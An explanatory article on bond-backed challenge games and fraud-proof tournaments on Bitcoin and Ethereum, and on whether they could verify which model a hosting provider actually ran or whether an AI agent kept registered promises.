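# Bond-backed challenge games for checking AI claims, and the capital needed to contest many claims at once

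## What is a bond-backed challenge game, and what could it check about AI?

A bond-backed challenge game is a way to decide whether to accept a claim that takes a lot of work to check. The party making the claim, called the asserter, puts up money as a bond. Other parties then have a fixed time to object. If nobody objects, the claim is accepted without being checked. If someone does, a referee decides who is right, and the loser forfeits money. Engineers built these games mainly for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and Ethereum, where they are called "fraud proofs" or "optimistic protocols". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins the two fields, describes a recent rush of proposals to use the same procedure for machine learning.

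Some companies host open models, meaning models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine their behavior) anyone may download. A customer asks for a model by name and gets text back, but nothing in the exchange shows that the named model wrote it. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes model names in such services as claims rather than cryptographic attestations. The host may be running an older version, a cheaper substitute, or a quantized copy, which saves memory by storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Few customers can run the model themselves to compare. For example, the smallest standard installation of the open model Kimi K2 takes 16 data-center GPUs when set up for long inputs.

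The customer's doubt is reasonable. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 hosted models trivial requests such as "name a random number" and compared the distributions of their one-word answers. Of 34 pairs of providers advertising the same model, ten differed more than the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. One endpoint sold as a vendor's own flagship was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of model access used in 187 academic papers, audited three of them, and found evidence consistent with false model names at some endpoints.

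Tests of this sort can only raise suspicion. Updated weights or a permitted form of quantization can produce the same deviation as fraud, and Bruckner's false-alarm and miss rates are equal at 7.3 percent, which is too high to justify taking someone's money on a single result. Wu and colleagues note that a host that recognizes test questions can send those to the real model and everything else to a cheap one. A challenge game checks whether a particular output came from a particular computation, which is a narrower question with a definite answer.

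### From claim to payout

The host must first make a claim precise enough to be proved false, and "This came from model M" is too vague. Wu and colleagues break an advertised service down into model family, version, numerical precision, decoding and serving settings, and interface behavior. To make a particular answer repeatable, the host must also fix the prompt and the random seed. It can fix the weights by publishing their hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data.

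The host backs its claim with a bond of, say, $1,000, which it forfeits if it loses the dispute. Taking all or part of the bond is called slashing. In some designs, the host locks up the money in advance. Others use an on-demand bond, which the host posts only when somebody opens a dispute, so its capital is free the rest of the time.

Then the challenge window opens, during which a doubter can dispute the claim before it becomes final. The window has to be long enough for the doubter to rerun the computation and get an objection through, even if someone tries to block it. Designers on Ethereum usually allow a week because they assume an attacker could delay messages to the blockchain for about that long, according to *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024).

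The customer, or anyone else with the prompt and the weights, now repeats the computation (re-execution) and gets different text. This challenger then posts its own bond, say another $1,000, and opens a dispute.

The verdict comes from a verification predicate, a fixed procedure that determines in bounded time whether a claim is correct. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) defines its predicate as a function that returns 1 if the assertion is correct under preset parameters and 0 otherwise. Both sides can run it privately beforehand, so an honest host knows before making a claim that it will win, and a challenger knows whether an objection is worth the money. The challenger recovers its $1,000 and collects a reward out of the host's bond if the predicate returns 0, but pays if it returns 1.

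In Lerner and Futoransky's design, a claim that no challenger contests is accepted without the predicate ever running in public. An uncontested answer in a challenge game therefore takes little more computation than producing the answer. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof of every result. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as producing the result itself.

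The drawback is that "final" means only that nobody objected in time. The lack of an objection is good evidence for a claim if somebody competent was watching, had the necessary data, could afford the bond and had a reason to object. Otherwise, it is very weak evidence. Allen and colleagues stress that every potential challenger needs the input. This is hard to arrange for a hosted model because prompts are often private, and the customer may be the only outsider who has them.

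### Halving a long disagreement

The game is useful because a weak referee can judge a computation, such as a model's run, that is far too large for it to repeat. This technique predates its use on blockchains. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) built on complexity theorists' work on rival provers to develop a method called refereed delegation. A client gives the same computation to several servers it does not trust, and gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. They built a prototype for Windows programs, and a fuller account followed in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

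The method treats a computation as a chain of states. A state is everything in the machine's memory at one moment, and a fixed rule turns each state into the next. If two parties start from the same state and claim to follow the same rule but reach different final states, there must be a first step where their states differ. The referee finds it by asking both parties for the hash of the state halfway through. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the later half; otherwise, it is in the earlier half. The referee then repeats the process on that half.

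Suppose the disputed computation has 1,024 steps, and the host's version first goes wrong at step 700. Both parties accept state 0 and disagree about state 1,024.

| Halving | State compared | Hashes match? | Stretch still in dispute | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 512 to 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | no | 512 to 768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | yes | 640 to 768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | no | 640 to 704 | 64 |
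| 5 | 672 | yes | 672 to 704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | yes | 688 to 704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | yes | 696 to 704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | no | 696 to 700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | yes | 698 to 700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | yes | 699 to 700 | 1 |

After ten halvings, the parties agree on state 699 and disagree on state 700. The referee then runs only the step from 699 to 700 to determine which party is wrong.

The host cannot escape an honest challenger by lying during the search. Throughout the search, the parties agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. The agreed starting state is always true because an honest challenger reports only true states. If the host gives a false hash at a midpoint, the search moves to the earlier half. If it gives a true one, the search moves to the later half, which still ends in the host's false state. Either way, the remaining stretch contains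 a false step, and the search continues until only that step is left.

The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, so a million steps take 20 and a trillion take 40. A referee can also cut the stretch into more than two pieces each round. In *BitVMX* (2024), a system for running such disputes on Bitcoin, *l* rounds of an *n*-way search cover up to *n*<sup>*l*</sup> steps. Two rounds of a 32-way search would cover 1,024 steps, as ten halvings would, but with more data to publish in each round. This trade-off matters where every round means a long wait. Checking the last step also takes work. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), one party supplies the pieces of memory that the step uses, and the referee checks them against the agreed hash before running the step.

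Refereed delegation requires a deterministic computation and at least one honest participant. Determinism ensures that honest parties always get identical results, which ordinary AI hardware does not guarantee. Arun and colleagues, who adapted the method to neural networks, point out that if every party is dishonest, the referee will still pick a winner and accept a wrong output.

### Three kinds of claim about AI

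A challenge game can help with a claim only if someone can write a verification predicate for it. Claims about AI fall roughly into three groups: computation, conduct and quality.

The host claims that a computation with specific weights, a specific prompt and specific settings produced a specific text. Re-running that computation can, at least in principle, serve as the predicate that decides whether the claim is true. The same applies to a developer's claim to have trained a model on a given dataset by a given procedure, though that computation is vastly longer.

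Claims about conduct concern AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a web browser. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the company that provides an agent registers promises and deposits collateral before anyone uses the agent. For example, it might promise that the agent will send email only to addresses on an approved list. Software records what the agent does, the provider publishes hashes of the record, and a user who finds a breach files a claim for verifiers to judge. The test for this promise is easy to write because it only has to compare addresses with a list. It is harder to ensure that the record is complete, since the hashes can be used to detect later changes to the record but not actions that were never recorded.

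Claims about quality, such as that a model is accurate or safe or that an answer is true, usually have no predicate to check. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, point out that the older method was made for fully specified deterministic computations whose inputs the referee can read, while a model under evaluation is a black box with an enormous range of possible inputs. They replace it with a protocol in which two rivals argue over which of two models is better. The referee can pick a model whose error rate is at most a chosen multiple of the better model's, for any multiple above 1, and needs to look up the correct answer to only one question. This saves a lot of work when each lookup is a laboratory experiment, as in their example of protein prediction. In general, however, the rivals' work grows exponentially with the size of the input, and the referee needs a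 source of correct answers, which nobody has for a claim like "this model is safe".

A developer can turn a quality claim into a computational one by naming a test and stating, for example, that the model scored 90 percent on these questions under this grading program. A challenge game could then settle whether the score is genuine, but not whether the test measures safety, however large the bonds. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that proving which model produced an answer does not make either the model or the answer trustworthy.

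### Who holds the money

Somebody has to hold the bonds, keep time and pay the winner. An escrow agent could do this if both sides trusted the agent. Most published designs use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly by agreeing on each change. On Ethereum and similar systems, the ledger can also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and release it by preset rules. Because every participating computer repeats every calculation, a smart contract can do very little computation as a referee, so halving suits it well.

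Bitcoin is more limited because its scripting language is restricted and has no built-in way for a program to remember how earlier disputes ended and schedule the next one accordingly. The parties must instead sign in advance every transaction they might need, and use timelocks to control the order. A timelock prevents a given sum of bitcoin from being spent in a given way until a set time has passed. It can serve as a challenge window, because the asserter may collect only after the lock expires and a challenger can step in until then. Lerner and Futoransky's design measures waiting in timelock periods, each of which might be one day.

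Open systems of this kind also face the Sybil attack, in which one party acts under many identities. New identities cost nothing, so an attacker could file a thousand false claims under a thousand names and leave an honest challenger to answer them all. Requiring a bond on every claim forces the attacker to put up money under each name. Nehab and colleagues warn that raising bonds to deter such attackers also shuts out honest participants who can't afford them.

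Lerner and Futoransky designed their Bitcoin game, a tournament called BATTLE, for bridges. A bridge lets people move bitcoin to another blockchain and back. When someone moves bitcoin back, an operator typically pays them from its own funds and then claims reimbursement from the bitcoin the bridge holds. The game is meant to stop operators from claiming reimbursement for payments they never made. The paper does not discuss AI, so applying its results on time and capital to hosted models or agents is an inference.

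## How does a tournament on Bitcoin timelocks settle a dispute?

Several bridge operators may claim reimbursement from the same bitcoin deposit, although at most one of them can be right, and any number of onlookers may object. In *BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025), the rival operators first eliminate each other, and the one who remains then answers every objection. Lerner and Futoransky designed the tournament for blockchains with smart contracts, where a program can look up who won one match and arrange the next. For the Bitcoin version, they had to get the same behavior without such a program.

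### Why Bitcoin makes a tournament hard

Bitcoin keeps money in outputs rather than in account balances. Each output has an amount and a locking script, which sets the conditions for spending it. A transaction uses up old outputs and creates new ones. A script can check a signature, compare a hash or enforce a wait. The wait that a tournament needs most is the relative timelock, which starts counting when the transaction that created the output enters the blockchain (Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues, *BitVM*).

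Bitcoin scripts have no loops, and a block holds at most 4 MB. Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues (2026) report in *BABE* that a program for checking a single compact cryptographic proof takes about 900 MB as Bitcoin script, which would fill about 225 blocks. Bitcoin also lacks covenants, rules about where an output's money may go next. A script can require the asserter's signature, but it can't require that the money go to the winner of a particular match.

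### Signing every possible match in advance

Before anyone deposits money, the participants sign a set of transactions that form a graph, because each one spends outputs that others create. Woll, Aumayr and colleagues, in *Bridging Bitcoin to Second Layers via BITVM2*, explain why the signatures are binding. The signers make fresh keys for each deposit, sign only the agreed transactions and delete the keys. Spending the deposit requires every signer's signature, so if even one signer really deletes its key, nobody can later spend the money except through the agreed transactions.

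The tournament uses spent outputs, instead of memory, to record what has happened. Suppose "the asserter collects" and "the challenger wins" are two pre-signed transactions that both need to spend the same small output. Once one of them spends it, the other is permanently invalid, and so is every later transaction that depends on the invalid one.

The first BitVM design used such a graph for a dispute between two parties known in advance, and only the named opponent could object. Both locked up collateral at the start, and a disagreement led to a halving search like the one in the previous section. Aumayr and colleagues estimated that the worst case would take 81 transactions and cost about $210 in fees at September 2024 prices.

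BitVM2 opened the challenger's role to anyone. A challenged operator must publish every intermediate result of the proof check, and any observer who finds a wrong result can rerun that part of the check on Bitcoin. Woll and colleagues ran a complete dispute on the live Bitcoin network on June 3, 2025. It took 42 blocks, or 7 hours and 36 minutes, and cost about $16,000 in fees. They give the same amount as the collateral required for each deposit.

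BitVM-family bridges had to build bonds into the signed graph at setup, which tied up capital before any dispute. Lerner and Futoransky consider a tournament impractical on Bitcoin under those terms because it has a great many possible matches.

### FLEX and the garbled circuit

*FLEX* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) describes a two-party dispute built on garbled circuits, with on-demand bonds on both sides. A garbled circuit is an encrypted program that another person can run on a single input without being able to read or alter its workings. Garg and colleagues explain plainly how such a circuit can settle a claim on Bitcoin.

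At setup, the asserter chooses a secret, publishes its hash and gives the challenger a garbled circuit that contains a proof checker. The asserter also prepares two random strings for each bit of the future proof, one for 0 and one for 1. To make a claim, the asserter publishes the proof on Bitcoin by revealing one string per bit. The revealed strings form a Lamport signature, which is simple enough for Bitcoin's scripts to check. They are also the keys for running the circuit on that proof.

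The challenger then runs the circuit on their own computer. If the proof is invalid, the circuit outputs the asserter's secret. The challenger can then block the claim by spending a Bitcoin output that requires a value matching the published hash. If the proof is valid, the circuit doesn't reveal the secret, so the challenger can't spend that output and the asserter wins when the timelock expires. The heavy computation happens on the challenger's computer, so Bitcoin only has to check some signatures and one hash.

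FLEX adds bonds to this exchange. The challenger opens the dispute and posts a bond, the asserter responds with its own, and the winner takes a reward from the loser's bond. The advance signatures fix only some fields of each transaction, so the bond can come from money that nobody had set aside at setup. The asserter's bond has to be on Bitcoin because, as Lerner and Futoransky point out, a dishonest asserter could leave a bond on the other blockchain unfunded and submit a forged claim on Bitcoin with nothing to lose.

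Some claims need evidence from both sides. For example, an asserter may prove that a payment appears on one branch of a blockchain while the challenger holds a longer branch without it. Lerner and Futoransky offer two ways to compare the proofs. The first puts both proofs into each circuit, which roughly doubles the circuit's size. The second has each circuit check only one proof and lets a Bitcoin script compare the two branches' scores. With the second method, if both proofs are valid, the challenger should win the asserter's bond but cannot, and only a separate long-term bond can punish the asserter.

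### Phase 1: rival asserters

Phase 1 is a knockout bracket. Setup fixes the pairings and includes every potential asserter by default. One with no claim does nothing and drops out when the first timelock expires. In each match, one party defends its claim and the other challenges it. An asserter with a correct claim wins in either role, because its own claim passes the verification predicate and a conflicting one fails.

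The signers cannot know who will reach the second round, so the graph must contain a match for every pair of asserters. With eight asserters, there are four possible pairings in the first round, eight in the second and 16 in the final. That makes 28 pairings, of which at most seven are played. With 1,000 asserters, there are 499,500 pairings and at most 999 matches are played. The number of pre-signed transactions therefore grows as the square of the number of asserters.

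Lerner and Futoransky track who is still in the tournament by giving each asserter a chain of "enabler" outputs, one per round. An asserter enters a round by spending the enabler for that round. The transaction that closes a match in the winner's favor also spends the loser's enabler for the next round, so the loser cannot enter it. Each match also has a "winner selector" output, which the winner must spend to advance. If both players stall, any third party can broadcast a pre-signed transaction that removes them both.

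Suppose only asserters 1, 4 and 8 out of eight take part, and asserter 4 has the correct claim. All three advance from the first round because their opponents never appear. In the second round, asserter 4 beats asserter 1, while asserter 8 again has no opponent. Asserter 4 then beats asserter 8 in the final, and asserter 4's last enabler activates the part of the graph that holds its Phase 2. The parts for the other seven asserters stay inactive because they all needed the selector that asserter 4 has spent.

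Lerner and Futoransky work through the cases in which both players, one player or neither is still enabled, and conclude that exactly one asserter is left at the end. Their argument supports only the weaker conclusion that at most one is left, since two finalists who both stall would both be out. An honest finalist would not stall, so this does not endanger a correct claim. They also allow an asserter to submit a different assertion in each match, a small departure from the original tournament. This does no harm, because an honest asserter has no reason to swap a correct assertion for a wrong one, and a dishonest asserter gains nothing by swapping one wrong assertion for another.

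Phase 1 cannot establish that the surviving claim is true, because a false claim wins if no honest operator has a claim to enter.

### Phase 2: one asserter against every challenger

Challengers have one timelock period to register against the survivor. If none does, the claim is accepted. Otherwise, the asserter has to win every dispute, because a single loss destroys the output it needs to collect. One honest challenger with one bond can therefore stop a false claim.

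An honest asserter faces the greater danger. An attacker could register hundreds of baseless challenges, hoping the asserter can't afford a bond for each and loses by default. BATTLE spreads the disputes over rounds and lets the asserter pay for later ones out of its earlier winnings. If each win pays one bond, an asserter that starts with one bond can double the number of disputes it takes on every round.

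| Round | Bonds in hand | Disputes | Bonds after winning | Challengers beaten in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 512 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

After *R* rounds, the asserter has beaten 2<sup>*R*</sup> − 1 challengers. Doubling the number of attackers adds only one round, and the starting capital stays at one bond however many there are. The attacker in this example loses 1,023 bonds.

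A random order, fixed at setup, assigns each challenger to a round. On Bitcoin, nobody can rearrange that order when some challengers fail to appear. Lerner and Futoransky therefore make the assigned round a deadline and let the asserter open any dispute earlier. Suppose an attacker controls the 512 challengers due in round ten, and nobody else registers. If the asserter had to wait for round ten, it would win nothing in the first nine rounds. Because it can start early, it takes on one challenger in round one and doubles the number each round, so it has beaten 511 of them by the end of round nine.

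Challengers do not get this flexibility. In Phase 2, a challenger must post its bond without delay, while the asserter may wait up to five timelock periods per round to post its answering bond. If a period is one day, a challenger assigned to round ten could have its money locked up for 45 days before the asserter has to respond. The constant starting capital also applies only to the asserter. A challenger who wants to contest many claims at once needs money for each of them, unless some rule limits how many are open.

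Fees slow the doubling. Lerner and Futoransky estimate that publishing a typical 128-byte proof cost about $160 at September 2025 fee levels, because Bitcoin needs roughly 400 bytes of signature data for every byte of proof. A specially designed 32-byte proof would cost about $40. They treat the publication cost as the minimum bond. A bond at that level would protect the winner from loss but leave nothing to reinvest. The asserter would enter a dispute with $320, half for the bond and half for the fee, and end with $320 again, from its own bond and the challenger's. It could never afford more than one dispute per round, so 1,023 challengers would take 1,023 rounds.

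Larger bonds restore the growth. With a $480 bond, a $160 fee, and the winner taking the loser's whole bond, the asserter starts with $640 and gains $320 per win. It needs 16 rounds to beat 1,023 challengers, or 12 with a $1,600 bond. The starting capital is still constant, but it must be many times the fee for the number of rounds to come close to the ten in the table.

### Time, money and storage

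Each round of Phase 1 takes six timelock periods. A bracket of 1,000 asserters has ten rounds, so it lasts 60 periods, or 60 days if a period is one day. Lerner and Futoransky call this "near the boundary of operational feasibility". To shorten it, they propose running several brackets in parallel, so that each asserter plays several matches per round. By their count, 16 parallel brackets would need four fewer rounds and last 36 periods. Each asserter would then need 16 bonds from the start, which they consider affordable because the bonds are small.

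The 60 days are a minimum as well as a maximum, because the timelocks on the enabler chains must expire even when only one asserter takes part. An honest operator with no rival would still wait the full 60 days. Lerner and Futoransky mention that an early-win rule could avoid this, but they left it out to keep the graph simple.

Phase 2 has a deadline of 5*R* + 2 periods for *R* rounds, or 52 periods for ten rounds. With 1,000 parties, a claim that runs the full length of both phases could take 112 days. Lerner and Futoransky suggest a smaller bridge, with about 20 asserters and 200 challengers, as a workable size. By the same formulas, Phase 1 would take 30 days at that size, an uncontested claim would be final after 31, and a claim that every challenger contested would take up to 72.

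More recent work suggests that the fees could be lower than $160. Garg and colleagues estimate the total on-chain cost of a garbled-circuit dispute at about $38 at January 2026 prices. Woll, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *BitVM3*, give about $9 for their own design, including only $0.20 for the challenge transaction, and expect smaller bonds as a result. These figures are for other protocols, but the proof that the asserter has to publish is a large part of the cost in all of them.

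Storage is a heavier burden. Each pair of operators prepares two garbled circuits, one for each direction of attack, and reuses them for every deposit. With *N* operators, each one therefore stores 2(*N* − 1) circuits. Lerner and Futoransky assume 50 to 500 MB per circuit, so each of 1,000 operators would need 0.1 to 1 TB.

That assumption depends on a special kind of proof. Garg and colleagues measure the garbled circuit for Groth16, a widely used proof system, at about 42 GiB. Each operator would need about 90 TB to store 1,998 of them. A smaller published circuit, of 12 MB, relies on a family of elliptic curves whose security many cryptographers do not accept, and Garg and colleagues report that nobody is pursuing it in practice. Their protocol, BABE, needs only about 22 MiB per pairing for Groth16, but it uses the circuit for a different purpose, so FLEX could not adopt it without changes.

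The signed transactions take up much less space than the circuits. For each new deposit, Lerner and Futoransky estimate five minutes of signing, five minutes of exchanging signatures and about 1 MB of data per operator. They put the total for 1,000 deposits at 2 GB. By their own figures, the circuits take at least 50 times as much, although they describe the two as the same order of magnitude. All of these numbers are estimates, and they have not reported building the system at that scale.

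### What happens when an assumption fails

No one can extend a deadline in the tournament. Lerner and Futoransky assume that keeping a transaction out of the blockchain for a full timelock period costs an attacker more than the attacker could gain. If this is false, an attacker can get a false claim accepted by blocking a challenger's registration for one period, or make an honest asserter lose a match by blocking its reply. A longer period is safer, but each extra day per period adds 60 days to a 1,000-party Phase 1.

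The attacker's gain is also hard to know. Lerner and Futoransky, discussing attacks that rewrite recent blocks, warn that a victim cannot see how many other payments the same attack would reverse. The same reasoning applies to censorship, because an attacker who fills the blocks for a day stops every dispute with a deadline on that day but pays for the block space only once.

They also assume that disputes do not crowd each other out. This is reasonable for one tournament. In a tenth round with 512 disputes, each side would publish about 51 KB per dispute, for a total of 52 MB, which fills 13 blocks and takes about two hours. Eleven such rounds in one day would use all of Bitcoin's capacity for that day. Fees would rise well before that, and a bond that covered them in a quiet month might no longer be enough. The $38 estimate from Garg and colleagues assumes a fee of 2.2 satoshis per virtual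 byte, Bitcoin's unit of transaction size. Woll and colleagues find that the rate needed for confirmation within two weeks has rarely exceeded about 50. At that rate, the same dispute would cost around $860.

Honest parties also have to act on time. An asserter whose computer is down for a period can lose by default. If the only honest challenger misses the registration period, the claim stands and Phase 2 does not reopen. The period must also allow time to run the circuit, which took about six minutes for the 42 GiB version when Garg and colleagues measured it.

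Reward recycling also requires that a winner can spend its reward immediately, even before the transaction that paid it has been confirmed. If the reward arrives late, an honest asserter with a perfect record may still be unable to fund the next round. Lerner and Futoransky suggest adding a confirmation period to each round, which would lengthen a ten-round Phase 2 by ten days.

### Is it permissionless?

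Lerner and Futoransky describe their challengers as "permissionless", which normally means anyone may take part without asking. This is true of BitVM2, where any observer can publish the transaction that disproves a false claim. Woll and colleagues also allow several people to pool the collateral for a challenge.

Besides money, a BATTLE challenger needs a garbled circuit from the asserter it wants to challenge, and the signed graph must include an enabler output and a FLEX dispute in its name. These all come from setup, so someone who wasn't included in setup and later notices a false claim has no transaction to broadcast, however good the evidence. The FLEX abstract states a more limited aim of improving bridges "in a permissioned challenge setting".

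The design could still let anyone join. Since the operators sign a new graph for each deposit, a newcomer could exchange circuits with everyone and join from the next deposit on, though it could not take part in disputes over earlier ones. But setup goes ahead only when every participant confirms that it succeeded, so anyone who joined could hold up a deposit by failing to sign. Lerner and Futoransky concede that a setup with about 1,000 participants carries "substantial operational risk", and they leave open how a bridge should choose its members.

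The tournament is therefore better described as "open to anyone who enrolls beforehand" than as "permissionless". The enrollment requirement may be tolerable for a bridge, because professional watchers can enroll in advance. It would matter more to the customer of a hosted model, who has no reason to enroll until an answer looks wrong.

### Development in 2026

Fernandez (2026) proves in *A formal analysis of FLEX and FLEX2* that the two-party dispute protocol is sound and enforceable on Bitcoin under standard cryptographic assumptions. The analysis covers FLEX disputes but not the tournament that joins them. Fernandez works at Fairgate Labs, as do Lerner and Futoransky.

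An asserter could also cheat during setup by handing over a garbled circuit that never releases the secret. A challenger who trusted the circuit would find out only after losing a dispute. The standard defense is to make many copies of the circuit and open a random selection for inspection, but according to Garg and colleagues, setup then takes hours with 42 GiB circuits. *Mosaic* (Khambhati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol meant to withstand cheating by either side, with a Rust implementation.

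The closest thing to a deployment is Union, a bridge that Rootstock Labs and Fairgate are building on BitVMX. According to Rootstock's *BitVMX Bridge*, anyone can become a verifier by posting a security bond. The bridge went live on a test network on May 27, 2026, but the test version can process only withdrawals that nobody contests. Rootstock's *Introducing Union Bridge on Testnet* lists dispute resolution and fraud proofs as not yet implemented and says the bridge has had no formal security audit. The roadmap from Rootstock (2026) schedules a second test version for the fourth quarter of 2026 and a launch with real bitcoin for 2027. None of these announcements mentions BATTLE, so a working dispute system in Union would not necessarily test the tournament.

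## How do other protocols keep many false claims from exhausting one honest party?

Dispute systems on Ethereum don't need BATTLE's pre-signed matches. Most of them serve rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions outside Ethereum and regularly post a short summary of the resulting state to a contract on Ethereum. Users withdraw money according to whichever state the contract accepts, so anyone who gets a false state accepted could take everything the contract holds.

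A Sybil attacker can post thousands of different false states for the same batch of transactions. At most one state is right, so an honest party needs only one claim of its own. It may still have to defend that claim against every rival, and it loses if its money or computing power runs out first.

### In sequence or in parallel

Canetti and colleagues describe two ways to run refereed delegation with many parties. In the sequential version, everyone still in the dispute takes part in one halving search per round, and each round removes at least one liar, so a thousand false claims can take a thousand rounds. In the parallel version, each party disputes all the claims it disagrees with in a single round, but the honest party then has to pay for a thousand disputes at once. Nehab and colleagues add that a designer can avoid both problems only by limiting who may take part.

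Arbitrum, a large rollup, let only a short list of approved parties take part in its original dispute system, because open participation would have allowed a delay attack. Each party could fight only one dispute at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker with *N* identities could exploit this. One identity backs a false state and the others back the true one. If the attacker can influence the order of transactions, the false identity faces its accomplices first, and each of them loses as slowly as possible. With a week on each side's clock, honest parties wait about 2*N* weeks. An attacker with ten identities could therefore cause a delay of about 20 weeks by posting ten bonds.

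### Losing on purpose

The accomplices can do this because they commit only to a final state. One of them can post the true final state, give a false hash at the midpoint and lose. If the contract rejected the true state as a result, a single accomplice could defeat it. If the contract removes only the accomplice, every honest party has to post its own bond and fight its own disputes, since honest parties can't tell allies from accomplices. Putting everyone who agrees on the final state into one team doesn't help either, because the members may disagree about the midpoints. A plain knockout bracket therefore fails, according to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*.

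The same paper introduced a stronger kind of claim, the computation hash. For a computation of 1,024 steps, the asserter hashes the state after each step, then hashes the results in neighboring pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, forming a Merkle tree. The last hash commits the asserter to the whole history of the computation as well as its result.

At each halving of the disputed stretch, whoever defends the claim must now reveal two hashes, one for each half. The contract hashes them together and checks that the result matches the hash already on record. Nobody can feasibly find a second pair that passes, so each claim allows only one valid move. The contract then compares the left-half hashes of the two rival claims to determine which half to search next.

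Someone who posts the true history can therefore only make the true move or stay silent. Silence does little damage, because any other honest party can defend the same claim. Honest strangers can share the work of defending a claim without trusting each other, and an accomplice posing as a defender can no longer lose the dispute on purpose as long as one honest defender meets the deadlines.

Hashing a computer's whole memory after every instruction is very slow, so in the multi-stage version of the tournament, participants first record a state only once every few million steps, then hold smaller tournaments with finer records over the disputed stretch. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* reports a test on a program that calculated electricity bills for 100 households in about 10 billion instructions. Recording a state every 2<sup>24</sup> steps (about 17 million) raised the running time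 from 109 to 250 seconds. One honest participant then beat 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes, with every program running on the same 48-core machine. The referee was an ordinary server, so there were no blockchain fees, and nobody tried to block messages during the test.

### Few matches, long waits

Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT) puts the competing histories into a bracket. An honest party facing *N* false claims plays about log<sub>2</sub> *N* matches, one at a time. In the single-stage version, that party needs one bond.

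On Ethereum, however, each match has to allow for a week of blocked messages, because the contract can't distinguish a blocked party from a silent one. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims would hold up a single-stage tournament for four weeks, or five if the attacker did block messages. With two stages, the same eight could hold it up for 16 weeks, and an attacker would need fewer than 80 bonds. These are a competitor's estimates, and Alvarez and colleagues had to fill in details that the original paper left open. But Nehab and colleagues, who include both inventors of PRT, accept the main point and give 22 weeks for a single-stage tournament against a very large attack.

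### Everyone at once

BoLD, the system that replaced Arbitrum's original one, also uses commitments to history but runs all the disputes in parallel. Each claim has a timer that runs only while no rival contradicts it. When a rival appears, the timer stops, and the defenders split the claim into two smaller claims, each with its own timer. The contract combines these times to decide which of the original claims wins. The time limit does not depend on the number of false claims. By Arbitrum's account, a dispute opened at the last moment of the usual seven-day window delays the result to 14 days at most.

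This speed requires the honest side to put up more capital. BoLD searches at three levels of detail, with a bond for each: 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to post a claim, 555 ETH at the middle level and 79 ETH at the lowest. The 3,600 ETH bond was worth about $9 million at the exchange rate Arbitrum used. An attacker who posts 100 false claims, at a cost of 360,000 ETH, can make the honest side put up 555 ETH against each of them and then abandon the disputes. The honest side needs 3,600 + 55,500 = 59,100 ETH before fees, or about a sixth of the attacker's outlay. It gets its bonds back and the attacker loses everything, but only if the honest side can raise the money in time. Arbitrum therefore provides a pooling contract that lets strangers combine their money behind one claim. Raising the upper bonds would increase the attacker's outlay relative to the honest side's, but Arbitrum estimates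 that a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a bond of a million ETH.

Optimism, another rollup, also runs its disputes in parallel but requires a bond for every move short of the final step. Optimism's *Bond Incentives* sets the bond at depth *d* of the search at

400,000 × 1.09493<sup>*d*</sup> units of gas, at 200 gwei per unit.

Gas is Ethereum's measure of work, and a gwei is a billionth of an ETH. The formula gives a bond of 0.08 ETH at the start and 60 ETH at the maximum depth of 73. Optimism chose the rising scale so that each bond covers the cost of answering the move. That cost is much higher near the maximum depth, where a player may have to publish a large amount of data. When a move is wrong, its bond goes to the player who countered it at the earliest point of disagreement.

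According to *OP Mainnet*, an assessment by the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT, a dispute that reaches the maximum depth requires a total of 691.23 ETH in bonds. The two sides alternate moves, so by the bond formula the side that moves first posts about 330 ETH and the other posts about 361 ETH.

Optimism's claims don't commit to the whole history. L2BEAT points out that a player can post a correct opening claim and follow it with false midpoints. But the game allows several replies to the same move, so an honest party can add the true reply beside an accomplice's false one. If the accomplice has left too little time on the clock, the contract adds at least three hours. L2BEAT also warns that winners receive the losers' entire bonds, so an attacker's identities can challenge each other at no cost.

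### Small groups and repeated losses

Nehab and colleagues designed the Dave protocol to keep the low cost of a bracket without its long waits. At the start of a round, the contract sorts the surviving claims by their number of past losses and divides them into groups of, say, four. Within each group, every claim meets every other at the same time. A claim that wins all its matches gets no new loss, and each of the others gets one. The contract removes a claim after 21 losses.

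The tolerance for losses lets Dave use short rounds. In PRT, one missed deadline eliminates a claim, so each match must include a spare week in case an attacker is blocking messages. In Dave, each side has only eight spare hours per match. Nehab and colleagues assume that an attacker can block messages for a week in total, which is 21 periods of eight hours. If a claim has 21 losses, blocking can't explain them all, so the contract can safely discard it. A round lasts 18 hours, with two for the moves and eight spare hours for each side. In most groups the false claims meet only each other, and three out of four take a loss.

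Sorting by past losses also matters because, without it, an attacker could concentrate all the losses in half its claims, leaving the other half with none, and then do the same with the remaining half.

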